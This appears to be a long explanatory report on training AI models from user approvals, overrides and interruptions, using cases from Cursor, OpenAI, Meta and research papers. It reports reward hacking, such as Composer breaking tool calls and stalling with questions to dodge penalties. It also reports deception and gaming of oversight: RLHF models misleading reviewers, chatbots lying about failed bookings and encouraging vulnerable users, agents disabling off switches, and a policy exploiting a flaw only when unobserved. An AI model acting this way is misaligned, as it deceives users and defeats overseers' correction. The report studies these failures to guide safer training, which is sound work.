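Training that rewards only approval favours Model B, which makes five times as many errors and gets nine times as many past its reviewers.

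Model A would also gain little from becoming more accurate. If it made no errors, programmers would still override 300 of its 10,000 actions, down from 394. If it instead made as many errors as before but learned to avoid the correct actions that programmers override, the number would drop to about 100.

Preventing one error avoids h − f overrides on average, where h is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override and f is the share of right outputs they override. If users resemble the testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, an agent that prevents 100 errors avoids at most about 14 refusals. If reviewers refuse right and wrong outputs equally often, training on their approvals does not reward the model more for right outputs than for wrong ones.

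### Code completion and the choice to suggest nothing

Some of the most detailed public accounts of this kind of training come from the makers of Cursor, a code editor. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit while they type, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company used these responses to train the version it released in September 2025.

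A programmer who ignores Tab will usually keep typing, which rejects the suggestion. Accepting a suggestion is therefore better evidence of attention than clicking "allow" in a permission prompt, although it doesn't show that the code was right.

In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

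0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15 and one with a 10% chance gets −0.15, so the model does best by showing the first and suppressing the second. To set a different threshold t, a company can reward acceptance with 1 − t and rejection with −t. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

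GitHub's competing product, Copilot, had earlier used something close to a dismissal filter. It scored the situation with a separate model and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing unwanted suggestions.

The method needs fresh data, because it uses people's responses to the current model to work out how to change that model. A log from last year would show how people responded to a different model's suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects responses and trains again, a cycle that took one and a half to two hours.

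The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. The company wanted the model to make fewer suggestions, and the nearly unchanged number of acceptances suggests that users lost little.

The total number of accepted suggestions is worth checking because it can fall while the acceptance rate rises. GitHub reports that the November 2025 release of Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature similar to Tab, showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about 4.5% fewer suggestions (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.955). Programmers may still have preferred the new release, since some had complained of too many suggestions, and users hid suggestions 25.6% less often. GitHub trained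 this feature with a separate grading model instead of users' raw responses.

Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* argues that an accept rate can be too high, because a company can raise it by showing only the most obvious suggestions. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, instead kept the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to increase the amount of code that users accepted.

An acceptance target can also make suggestions less ambitious. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It then began to also count the accepted characters that stayed in the code. When GitHub separately tried reinforcement learning, an early version instead padded its completions with comments until the company added a penalty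 for unnecessary ones.

People's preference for the familiar affects ordinary writing too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that models write less varied text after training on human preferences, and cites earlier work that attributes this partly to raters favouring familiar text. But it also cites evidence that improbable text is often defective, so reviewers who reject unfamiliar outputs may be right much of the time. A company would have to examine what its model has stopped producing to know whether anything useful was lost.

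### How Cursor's agent escaped penalties

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model and runs it through a set of tests before release. The company can ship a new version every five hours. In a comparison with real users, it reported these changes for Composer 1.5:

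| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

The gains are modest, but the first measure is better than a count of approvals. If a programmer carelessly approves an edit and removes it half an hour later, the removal is evidence that something was wrong with the edit.

The training also went wrong in two ways, both of which left users with less work to judge. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are structured instructions to the editor. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

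The effect resembles that of the reward for Tab, except that nobody intended it. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a broken call scores 0, an agent with a 30% chance of success averages −0.4 if it tries and 0 if it breaks the call. Breaking the call gives a better score whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

The other failure was harder to recognise, because asking the user a question is often sensible. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The reward never stopped favouring more questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share.

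Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work are less forgiving, so each trick "essentially becomes a bug report" that the company can use to fix its training.

This is a good argument about failures that users notice, since someone who asked for an edit and got a broken tool call has an obvious reason to complain. It is much weaker for errors that users miss, because a programmer who doesn't see a bug won't report it, and the faulty edit stays in the code just as a good one would. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a bug may take weeks to appear. Cursor says that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but a reward based on users' responses doesn't capture the errors they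 haven't found yet.

Cursor expects longer tasks to bring clearer feedback, since the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. The user will also have more code to check at once, which could make errors easier to miss.

Cursor trains on simulated coding tasks as well as user responses. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on these tasks, with rewards that depend on correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. The model still developed unwanted habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor added rewards to correct them. Even so, a test of whether code works can penalise a bug that a hurried programmer would approve.

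### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

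OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames users' ratings for the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update, which added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, so the ratings weren't necessarily the main cause. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

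OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard tests looked good but didn't measure sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but a trial based on ratings and preferences can show only that people like a model trained on ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the user figures look good.

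A live experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user feedback better, because the researchers varied only the weight they gave it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on that prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned each user to one version.

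| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often added a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to every message. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Goodbyes and hearts were correlated in the log, but ending a conversation early doesn't improve it.

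The Love reactions that training rewarded were also very rare. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so a 28% rise means about 280 more per million messages, while the change in tone affected everyone. Han and colleagues consider the moderate version a healthy balance. They also found that their prediction model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely react to a refusal with Love. The separate safety reward had to counteract this.

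Newer evidence suggests that users can give high ratings to conversations with more serious problems than a cheerful tone. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm.

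Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI system, and they mostly measured the potential for harm, not harm itself. But they found users who sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it. A rating given at the time can't include that regret. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores responses by how much people are expected to like them. Although it was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, it sometimes preferred the response with more potential for harm.

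### Can approval training teach a model to mislead?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that reviewers became worse at catching a model's errors after it had been trained for approval. The study used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward designed to imitate human judgements. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

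Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points in the three versions of the experiment, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs that people rejected, which corresponds to h, fell sharply:

| Task and source of the reward | h before training | h after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general human preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
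| Programming, two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Reviewers checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, but its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewer wrote. Its wrong answers had also become more persuasive, with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments.

The experiment had serious flaws, although its result looks like a direct demonstration of training that lowers h. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The code also never gave the story to the model that calculated the reward. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to be right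 and could increase its reward only by sounding right.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the part with human reviewers. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the model that calculated the reward, but kept their other changes, accuracy ended up little better than guessing. But it didn't fall during training as it had in the original set-up, so the missing text alone may not explain the original result. In the programming task, the limits on length affected about a third of the problems. Chandna and colleagues suggest the limits may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't rerun that training.

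The original researchers replied that real reviewers also work with limited information. This is true of many override logs, though it is a weak defence of a paper that presented its set-up as standard RLHF. A programmer who sees only a request to run "python3 setup.py" is much like a judge who hasn't read the story. If the log records approvals from such prompts, training can reward requests for being convincing, with little means of rewarding safety. Showing reviewers what the script does would improve both their decisions and the training data.

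In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a more extreme case with simulated users. One chatbot had to book travel with a tool that returned an error. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

In another setting, the chatbot played a therapist, and only 2% of its simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. It learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A company that monitored only the average approval rate would see that rate rise.

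The researchers tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect than lying about a ticket. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had often missed the problem even before this training.

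These experiments show what training can produce when some users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users do so, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. The problems at OpenAI and Meta are better evidence of what happens with real people, and they were much milder. Carroll worked on both these experiments and the critique of Wen's. The critique accepts that training on user feedback has misled people in practice, and questions only how far the earlier results apply to standard RLHF with paid raters.

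### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Reviewers don't have to be badly biased for training to produce a badly biased model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a common form of training that seeks a high reward without letting the model move too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the chance of a response y after training is proportional to

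(chance of y before training) × e^(β·reward of y)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the error rate, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose users state a false belief, and a model agrees with them in 10% of its responses and corrects them in the other 90%. Asked to choose between an agreeing response and a correcting one, raters prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time. In the standard method for turning such choices into rewards, agreement then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Each increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5:

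| Strength of training, β | Responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 86% |

Training on the raters' 60 to 40 split produces a model that agrees with falsehoods most of the time. The same would happen if programmers slightly preferred commands with reassuring descriptions and the agent sometimes wrote reassuring descriptions that were misleading.

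If the model never agreed with false beliefs to begin with, this process would have nothing to amplify, which is a good reason to look for bad habits before training on approvals. Checking the average reward may not be enough, because under strong training a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones. The habit of agreeing can then grow even where agreement gets a lower reward on average.

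In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in reward were common and that the model's behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty is just large enough to stop the model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than it did before training, and it changes the other effects of training as little as possible. To check that the penalty works, a developer needs examples in which the user is known to be wrong, and an approval or an override doesn't establish that.

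## Learning from interruptions without learning to avoid them

When a company trains a system on approvals, it can mostly treat each output as a separate case. But when a robot or coding agent works through a long task, each action affects the situation it will be in when somebody next steps in. An interruption is an override partway through such a task, in which a person stops the system or temporarily takes over its controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists interruptibility among its principles for AI agents and recommends that developers build the override mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning. Even if the mechanism always works, though, an agent that keeps learning may learn to avoid interruptions, which nobody intended.

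### A robot stopped at the door

Suppose a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors, which earns a reward of 0.6, or go outside to fetch a box, which earns 1 because fetching matters more. Rain would damage the robot, so whenever it nears the door in wet weather, a supervisor stops it and it earns nothing. It rains half the time, and the robot can't detect rain from inside. Heading for the door earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days, when the supervisor would have let it out.

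This is a simplified version of an example in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They also worry about a worse outcome, in which an agent learns to interfere with its stop button. This could happen if interruptions reduce the agent's reward, because training then reinforces any behaviour that makes them less likely.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Cursor ran into a similar problem when it discarded its coding agent's broken tool calls.

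### What safe interruptibility requires

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, rather than as an event in its environment. When the supervisor presses the button, the robot switches to a substitute behaviour such as standing still, and the learning algorithm records "stood still" as the action.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the best behaviour for a world without them. More exactly, for any rule for when to interrupt and any substitute behaviour, there must be some schedule of interruption probabilities θ, rising towards 1, under which the agent's own choices come to earn as much as the best uninterrupted choices would from the same situations.

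θ is the chance that the button works when somebody presses it. It has to start below 1, because a robot that never gets past the door can't learn what is on the other side. In one schedule that satisfies their proof, the button fails with probability 1/√n on the nth visit to a situation, which is 10% on the 100th visit and 1% on the 10,000th. The designers can make failures rarer, but the robot then explores more slowly. Few supervisors would accept either failure rate for a robot that could hurt someone.

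Whether an agent meets the definition depends on a small detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the future reward from each action in each situation. This estimate is written Q. After every step, they move the estimate for the latest action towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available next)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action that came next)

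Here r is the reward just received and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the robot has reached the door, where going through is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. If we ignore the reduction from γ, Q-learning values the walk to the door at 1, because going through is the best action there, whether or not the supervisor allowed it. Sarsa values the walk at 0.5, because it averages over what happened next. The Q-learning robot keeps going to the door, while the Sarsa robot stays inside and sorts boxes.

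Sarsa needs only a small change. "Safe Sarsa" calculates its target using an action drawn from the robot's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of the action the supervisor imposed.

The proofs for both methods assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, so they don't cover irreversible damage. They also assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and they guarantee good behaviour only in the limit. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They left open whether the same is possible for policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly.

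The most important assumption for anyone with an override log is that the reward is correct. A safely interruptible robot will keep heading for the door when it rains, and the supervisor must stop it every time. That is fine if the stops are unrelated to the task. But if the designers forgot to penalise getting wet, the interruptions are evidence of their mistake, and the robot learns nothing from them.

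### Which algorithms ignore interruptions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case where the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose, whether a supervisor or a faulty motor changed it. They compared Q-learning with two versions of Sarsa. "Virtual Sarsa" learns from the action the agent would have chosen next, as Safe Sarsa does, and "empirical Sarsa" learns from the action that took place. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward.

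Two of their tests used small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky on the way to its goal for a small reward, but many of its moves after that would be random.

| Algorithm | Response to modified actions | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | No | Yes |
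| Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Allows for later ones but not the current one | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Allows for all of them | Yes | No |

Every algorithm passed one test and failed the other. An agent that ignores interruptions will also ignore damage to itself, because it observes both as a difference between the action it chose and the action that happened.

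Designers can get both cases right by choosing which action the training data record. If the data record the move the drunk agent attempted, Q-learning treats its stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. But recording only attempted actions can spoil the warehouse robot's training. If the log shows that the robot went through the door and earned nothing, when the supervisor had stopped it, even Q-learning will value going through at 0.5 and keep the robot indoors. A log of interruptions should therefore store both the attempted action and the executed one.

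In a third experiment, the reward had a flaw the agent could exploit. A supervisor checked the agent's policy in a simulation and stopped the real task if the policy exploited the flaw there. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa exploited it in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor kept stopping them. The evolution strategy earned the most reward because it learned to exploit the flaw only in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider the two low-scoring agents arguably preferable, since they made the faulty reward obvious.

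Whether an algorithm learns to avoid interruptions depends on whether they affect the score that training tries to raise. A coding agent trained on users' approval may well be closer to the evolution strategy than to Q-learning in this respect. If a task that a user stopped scores lower than one the user let finish, the reassuring result for Q-learning probably doesn't apply. Earlier researchers had suggested that the difference was whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about the best possible one. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions.

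Interruptions can also cause problems even when the system has stopped learning. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated drones whose navigation policy keeps a memory of recent observations. During an override, that memory fills with the results of manoeuvres the policy didn't choose, and the drones were more likely to collide after the override ended. The best redesign, which gave the policy information about the interruption, cut these collisions by 74%. For such systems, the log's outcome field should also cover the period after the person hands back control.

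### Imitating a human blocker

Nobody can watch an agent through 100 million steps of training, so a developer might train a model to take over from the person who interrupts. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this on three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. The agent made a safe move instead and received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the blocker, on these decisions and let it supervise the game at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

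In Pong and Space Invaders, the blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 30%. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need interruptions again after it has stopped needing them.

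Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but dying at the right moment let the agent replay that level and score more points. An early blocker worked well for 16 million frames. Then the agent found a way of dying that looked unlike anything in the blocker's training data, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames. The retrained blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Someone with a much larger override log could probably also gain a lot by checking its labels before training on it.

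The human time needed is

time per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of a person's time (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). The agent was a beginner and attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break. Learning from a person's interruptions takes more of that person's time as the agent improves. If one in 1,000 of a coding agent's commands is dangerous and a programmer takes ten seconds to read each command, collecting 120 examples would take 333 hours, even if the programmer never missed one.

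### Learning from corrections in robotics

Interruptions are more informative when the person shows the system what to do instead. In *MILE* (2025), Korkmaz and Bıyık started with a robot arm that couldn't fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, even after training on 120 human demonstrations. A person watched it and could take over with a game controller at any time. After four rounds of training, with three new attempts in each, the robot succeeded 80% of the time. Other imitation methods barely improved.

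Later work has extended this to harder tasks. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) used corrections to improve a pretrained two-armed robot that had to pick up a bottle and push it into the side pocket of a backpack. The robot succeeded in 15 of 30 test attempts, while the best competing method never did. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, a leading earlier method.

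These conditions are favourable because an operator watches one robot during a fairly short session, and anyone can see whether the bottle is in the pocket. Even so, the corrections are imperfect. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, warns that methods that treat people's interventions as expert guidance can learn hesitant or mistaken behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues deal with this by measuring how much operators' actions vary. Operators were consistent when picking up a decorative knot but not when the task called for precision. The robot has to stay close to the operators' actions where they are consistent, and can rely more on the task's reward where they vary. *BEE* (2026) does the same for each dimension of a movement, since a person's correction may be reliable in one direction and variable in another.

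Consistency is a reasonable guide to quality when skilled operators are trying to do the task well, but it would be a poor one for permission prompts, because the most consistent reviewer is the one who approves everything.

### What a supervisor's silence means

Korkmaz and Bıyık's method also learns from the periods when the person does nothing. They write that choosing not to intervene "means the robot's actions were already good enough". That is a fair approximation when someone holding a controller is watching a single robot arm, but it is false when a programmer has left a coding agent running during lunch.

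Their own model helps to explain why silence can be weak evidence even when the person is watching. It gives the chance of an intervention as

Φ(advantage − c)

where the advantage is how much better the person's own action would be than what they expect the robot to do, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. If the advantage is 2 and c is 1, the person intervenes 84% of the time. If c is 3, they intervene only 16% of the time, although the robot is behaving just as badly.

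But c is a fixed number in this model, so a supervisor is as ready to step in at the end of a shift as at the start. The model also has no term for looking away. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two other limitations. People may misjudge what the robot is about to do, and they may wait to see whether it recovers.

The error rate e and the two override rates, h and f, show how much silence is worth. The share of actions without an override that are wrong is

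e(1 − h) / [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time and its supervisor never blocks a correct action.

| Share of errors the supervisor catches (h) | Share of uninterrupted actions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 13.6% | 8.8% |
| 0% | 10% |

When an attentive supervisor doesn't interrupt, the chance that the AI has made an error falls from 10% to about 1%. It barely falls if the supervisor catches only 13.6% of errors, as the testers who each saw one dangerous command did.

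A blocker trained on that supervisor's decisions would perform badly, because by the time the log held 120 blocked dangerous commands, it would also hold about 760 that the supervisor had let through, all labelled safe. Saunders and colleagues could treat an unblocked frame as safe because somebody had looked at every frame, and they still had to correct the labels. An organisation that wants to label commands safe because nobody blocked them needs a record of whether anyone was watching and an estimate of h from planted errors.

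### Allowing for imperfect supervisors

Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight participants supervise a simulated robot on three tasks to find out when people intervene. The quality of the robot's latest action hardly differed between moments when people intervened and moments when they didn't. Progress over the preceding steps predicted interventions much better, because people tended to take over once the robot had stalled or regressed. The action just before an interruption therefore may not be the mistake, and the log will show no objection to some of the actions that caused the stall.

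The researchers turned this into a simple model in which a person intervenes with one probability if recent progress falls below a threshold and with another if it doesn't. Simulated supervisors built on this model ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did, while simulations that reacted to each bad action matched that order less closely. The result is encouraging, but the study had far too few participants and algorithms to settle the question.

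*Q-OIL* gives the robot a bonus for the corrected actions, to encourage it to explore what the person tried. Reinforcement learning normally passes the value of a reward back to the steps that led to it, so the bonus could easily make the mistake that prompted a correction look valuable, and the robot would learn to seek interruptions. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this by keeping a second estimate of value that leaves out the bonus, and using it to judge earlier steps. Without this separation, performance fell as they raised the bonus.

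Other methods do the opposite and penalise whatever the robot did just before an interruption. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that this works only if the interruptions provide enough information about the task. If the supervisor steps in at every action except the best one, the robot can avoid interruptions only by doing the task perfectly. In one of the paper's simulations, though, the supervisor interrupted a lunar lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. The lander learned to stay away from the ground, which would give it an excellent override rate even though it never landed.

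Pronovost and colleagues added a second penalty for departing from the policy the agent started with. Many policies avoid interruptions, and this penalty favours the one closest to what the agent already knew about landing. With it, the lander learned to land. The method also worked when interruptions came late, or when the supervisor sometimes missed errors or stepped in needlessly. All the supervisors were simulated. The method also depends on a useful starting policy, and it brought no meaningful improvement when the starting policy contained no information beyond the interruptions themselves.

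In *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan use a separate model, rather than the person, to decide when a human should step in. They point out that supervisors get tired, miss danger and sometimes intervene for no good reason. In one driving simulation, a model trained to copy people's interventions called for a human takeover when the car was safe, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards. In their system, the separate model asks for help, and the person then judges whether the request was justified and whether their own intervention went better than the last one. These judgements involve less time pressure than deciding whether to grab the wheel. However, the person no longer has to watch between requests, so if the model misses a danger, there may be nobody ready to interrupt.

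## Deciding whether and how to train on an override log

An organisation can use an override log to find faults for people to fix, to build test cases, to train a model on labels that experts have checked, or to train it on reviewers' raw responses. Training on raw responses relies most on the reviewers being right, so it needs the most evidence of their accuracy beforehand.

### Find out what the responses mean

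An override doesn't always mean the output was wrong. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides (88%), they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, which put the decision off rather than rejecting the advice. A dismissal filter trained on these overrides could hide an alert that many doctors meant to act on later.

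Acceptances are just as ambiguous. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a human label as a measurement that depends on the item, the person labelling it and the context. A programmer who clicks "allow" may be judging the command correct or only letting the agent continue, and the click is a label for correctness only in the first case.

An easy way to find out what reviewers' responses mean is to pick 50 recent decisions at random and ask the reviewers, within a day or so, what they meant. If many say "not now" or "I didn't really look", the organisation shouldn't train on the responses as judgements of correctness. Adding a "later" button may help more than any analysis of the old log.

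### Measure how often reviewers are right

The next step is to measure h, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and f, the share of right outputs that they override by mistake. When training rewards approval, the share of right outputs that earn the reward exceeds the share of wrong outputs that do by h − f.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a checker that makes random mistakes. The result depends on the share of bad outputs the checker rejects minus the share of good outputs it rejects. If this difference is above zero, the model still learns, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is below zero, the model gets worse. For the testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the difference is at most 0.136, so a model would learn from them at most about a seventh as fast as from perfect reviewers.

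Some experiments suggest this is tolerable. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model's average test score peaked at 0.89 when the checker wrongly accepted 5% of bad programs and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones. With both rates at 40%, it still peaked at 0.85. Each figure comes from a single run.

But people's mistakes aren't random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens. In one study, the checker rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this and ended with an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A programmer who approves any script with a familiar name makes a similar mistake, which an agent could learn to exploit. The organisation therefore needs a separate h for each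 important kind of error, and it can measure each one with planted errors.

It can't take the figure from elsewhere. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts, depending on the set-up. That means h was between 33% and 60%, far above 13.6%.

If h and f are known, there is a standard correction. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use it to check a model's predictions against unreliable labels. Applied to an override log, it is

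corrected label = (response − f)/(h − f)

where the response is 1 for an override and 0 for an acceptance. Take Agent B, the hypothetical agent with 2,000 wrong actions in 10,000, whose reviewers have an h of 13.6% and an f of 0.35%. Each of its 300 overrides counts as about 7.5 errors and each acceptance as about −0.026. The total comes to 2,000, as it should.

The correction assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch every wrong action. Suppose 1,000 of Agent B's errors are easy to see and 1,000 are inside scripts, where nobody catches them. The corrected total is still right, but the corrected labels count the visible errors as about 2,000 and the hidden ones as zero. A model trained on these labels would learn nothing about avoiding the hidden ones. Gupta and Joshi report a similar failure, in which a correction that used the true error rates didn't work on wrong labels that followed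 the model's own mistakes.

Without planted errors, the rates h and f are hard to recover from the log. Hanada and Futami explain that the rates generally can't be determined from one reviewer's responses, and that neither more data nor a majority vote generally removes the bias. The rates can be estimated if three or more reviewers judge the same outputs and make mistakes independently, but programmers who all see the same uninformative prompt will tend to make the same mistakes.

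The measurements also go out of date. If h falls after a new release, the old correction no longer applies, and the agent may have started making errors that are harder to see.

### Keep some of the evidence out of training

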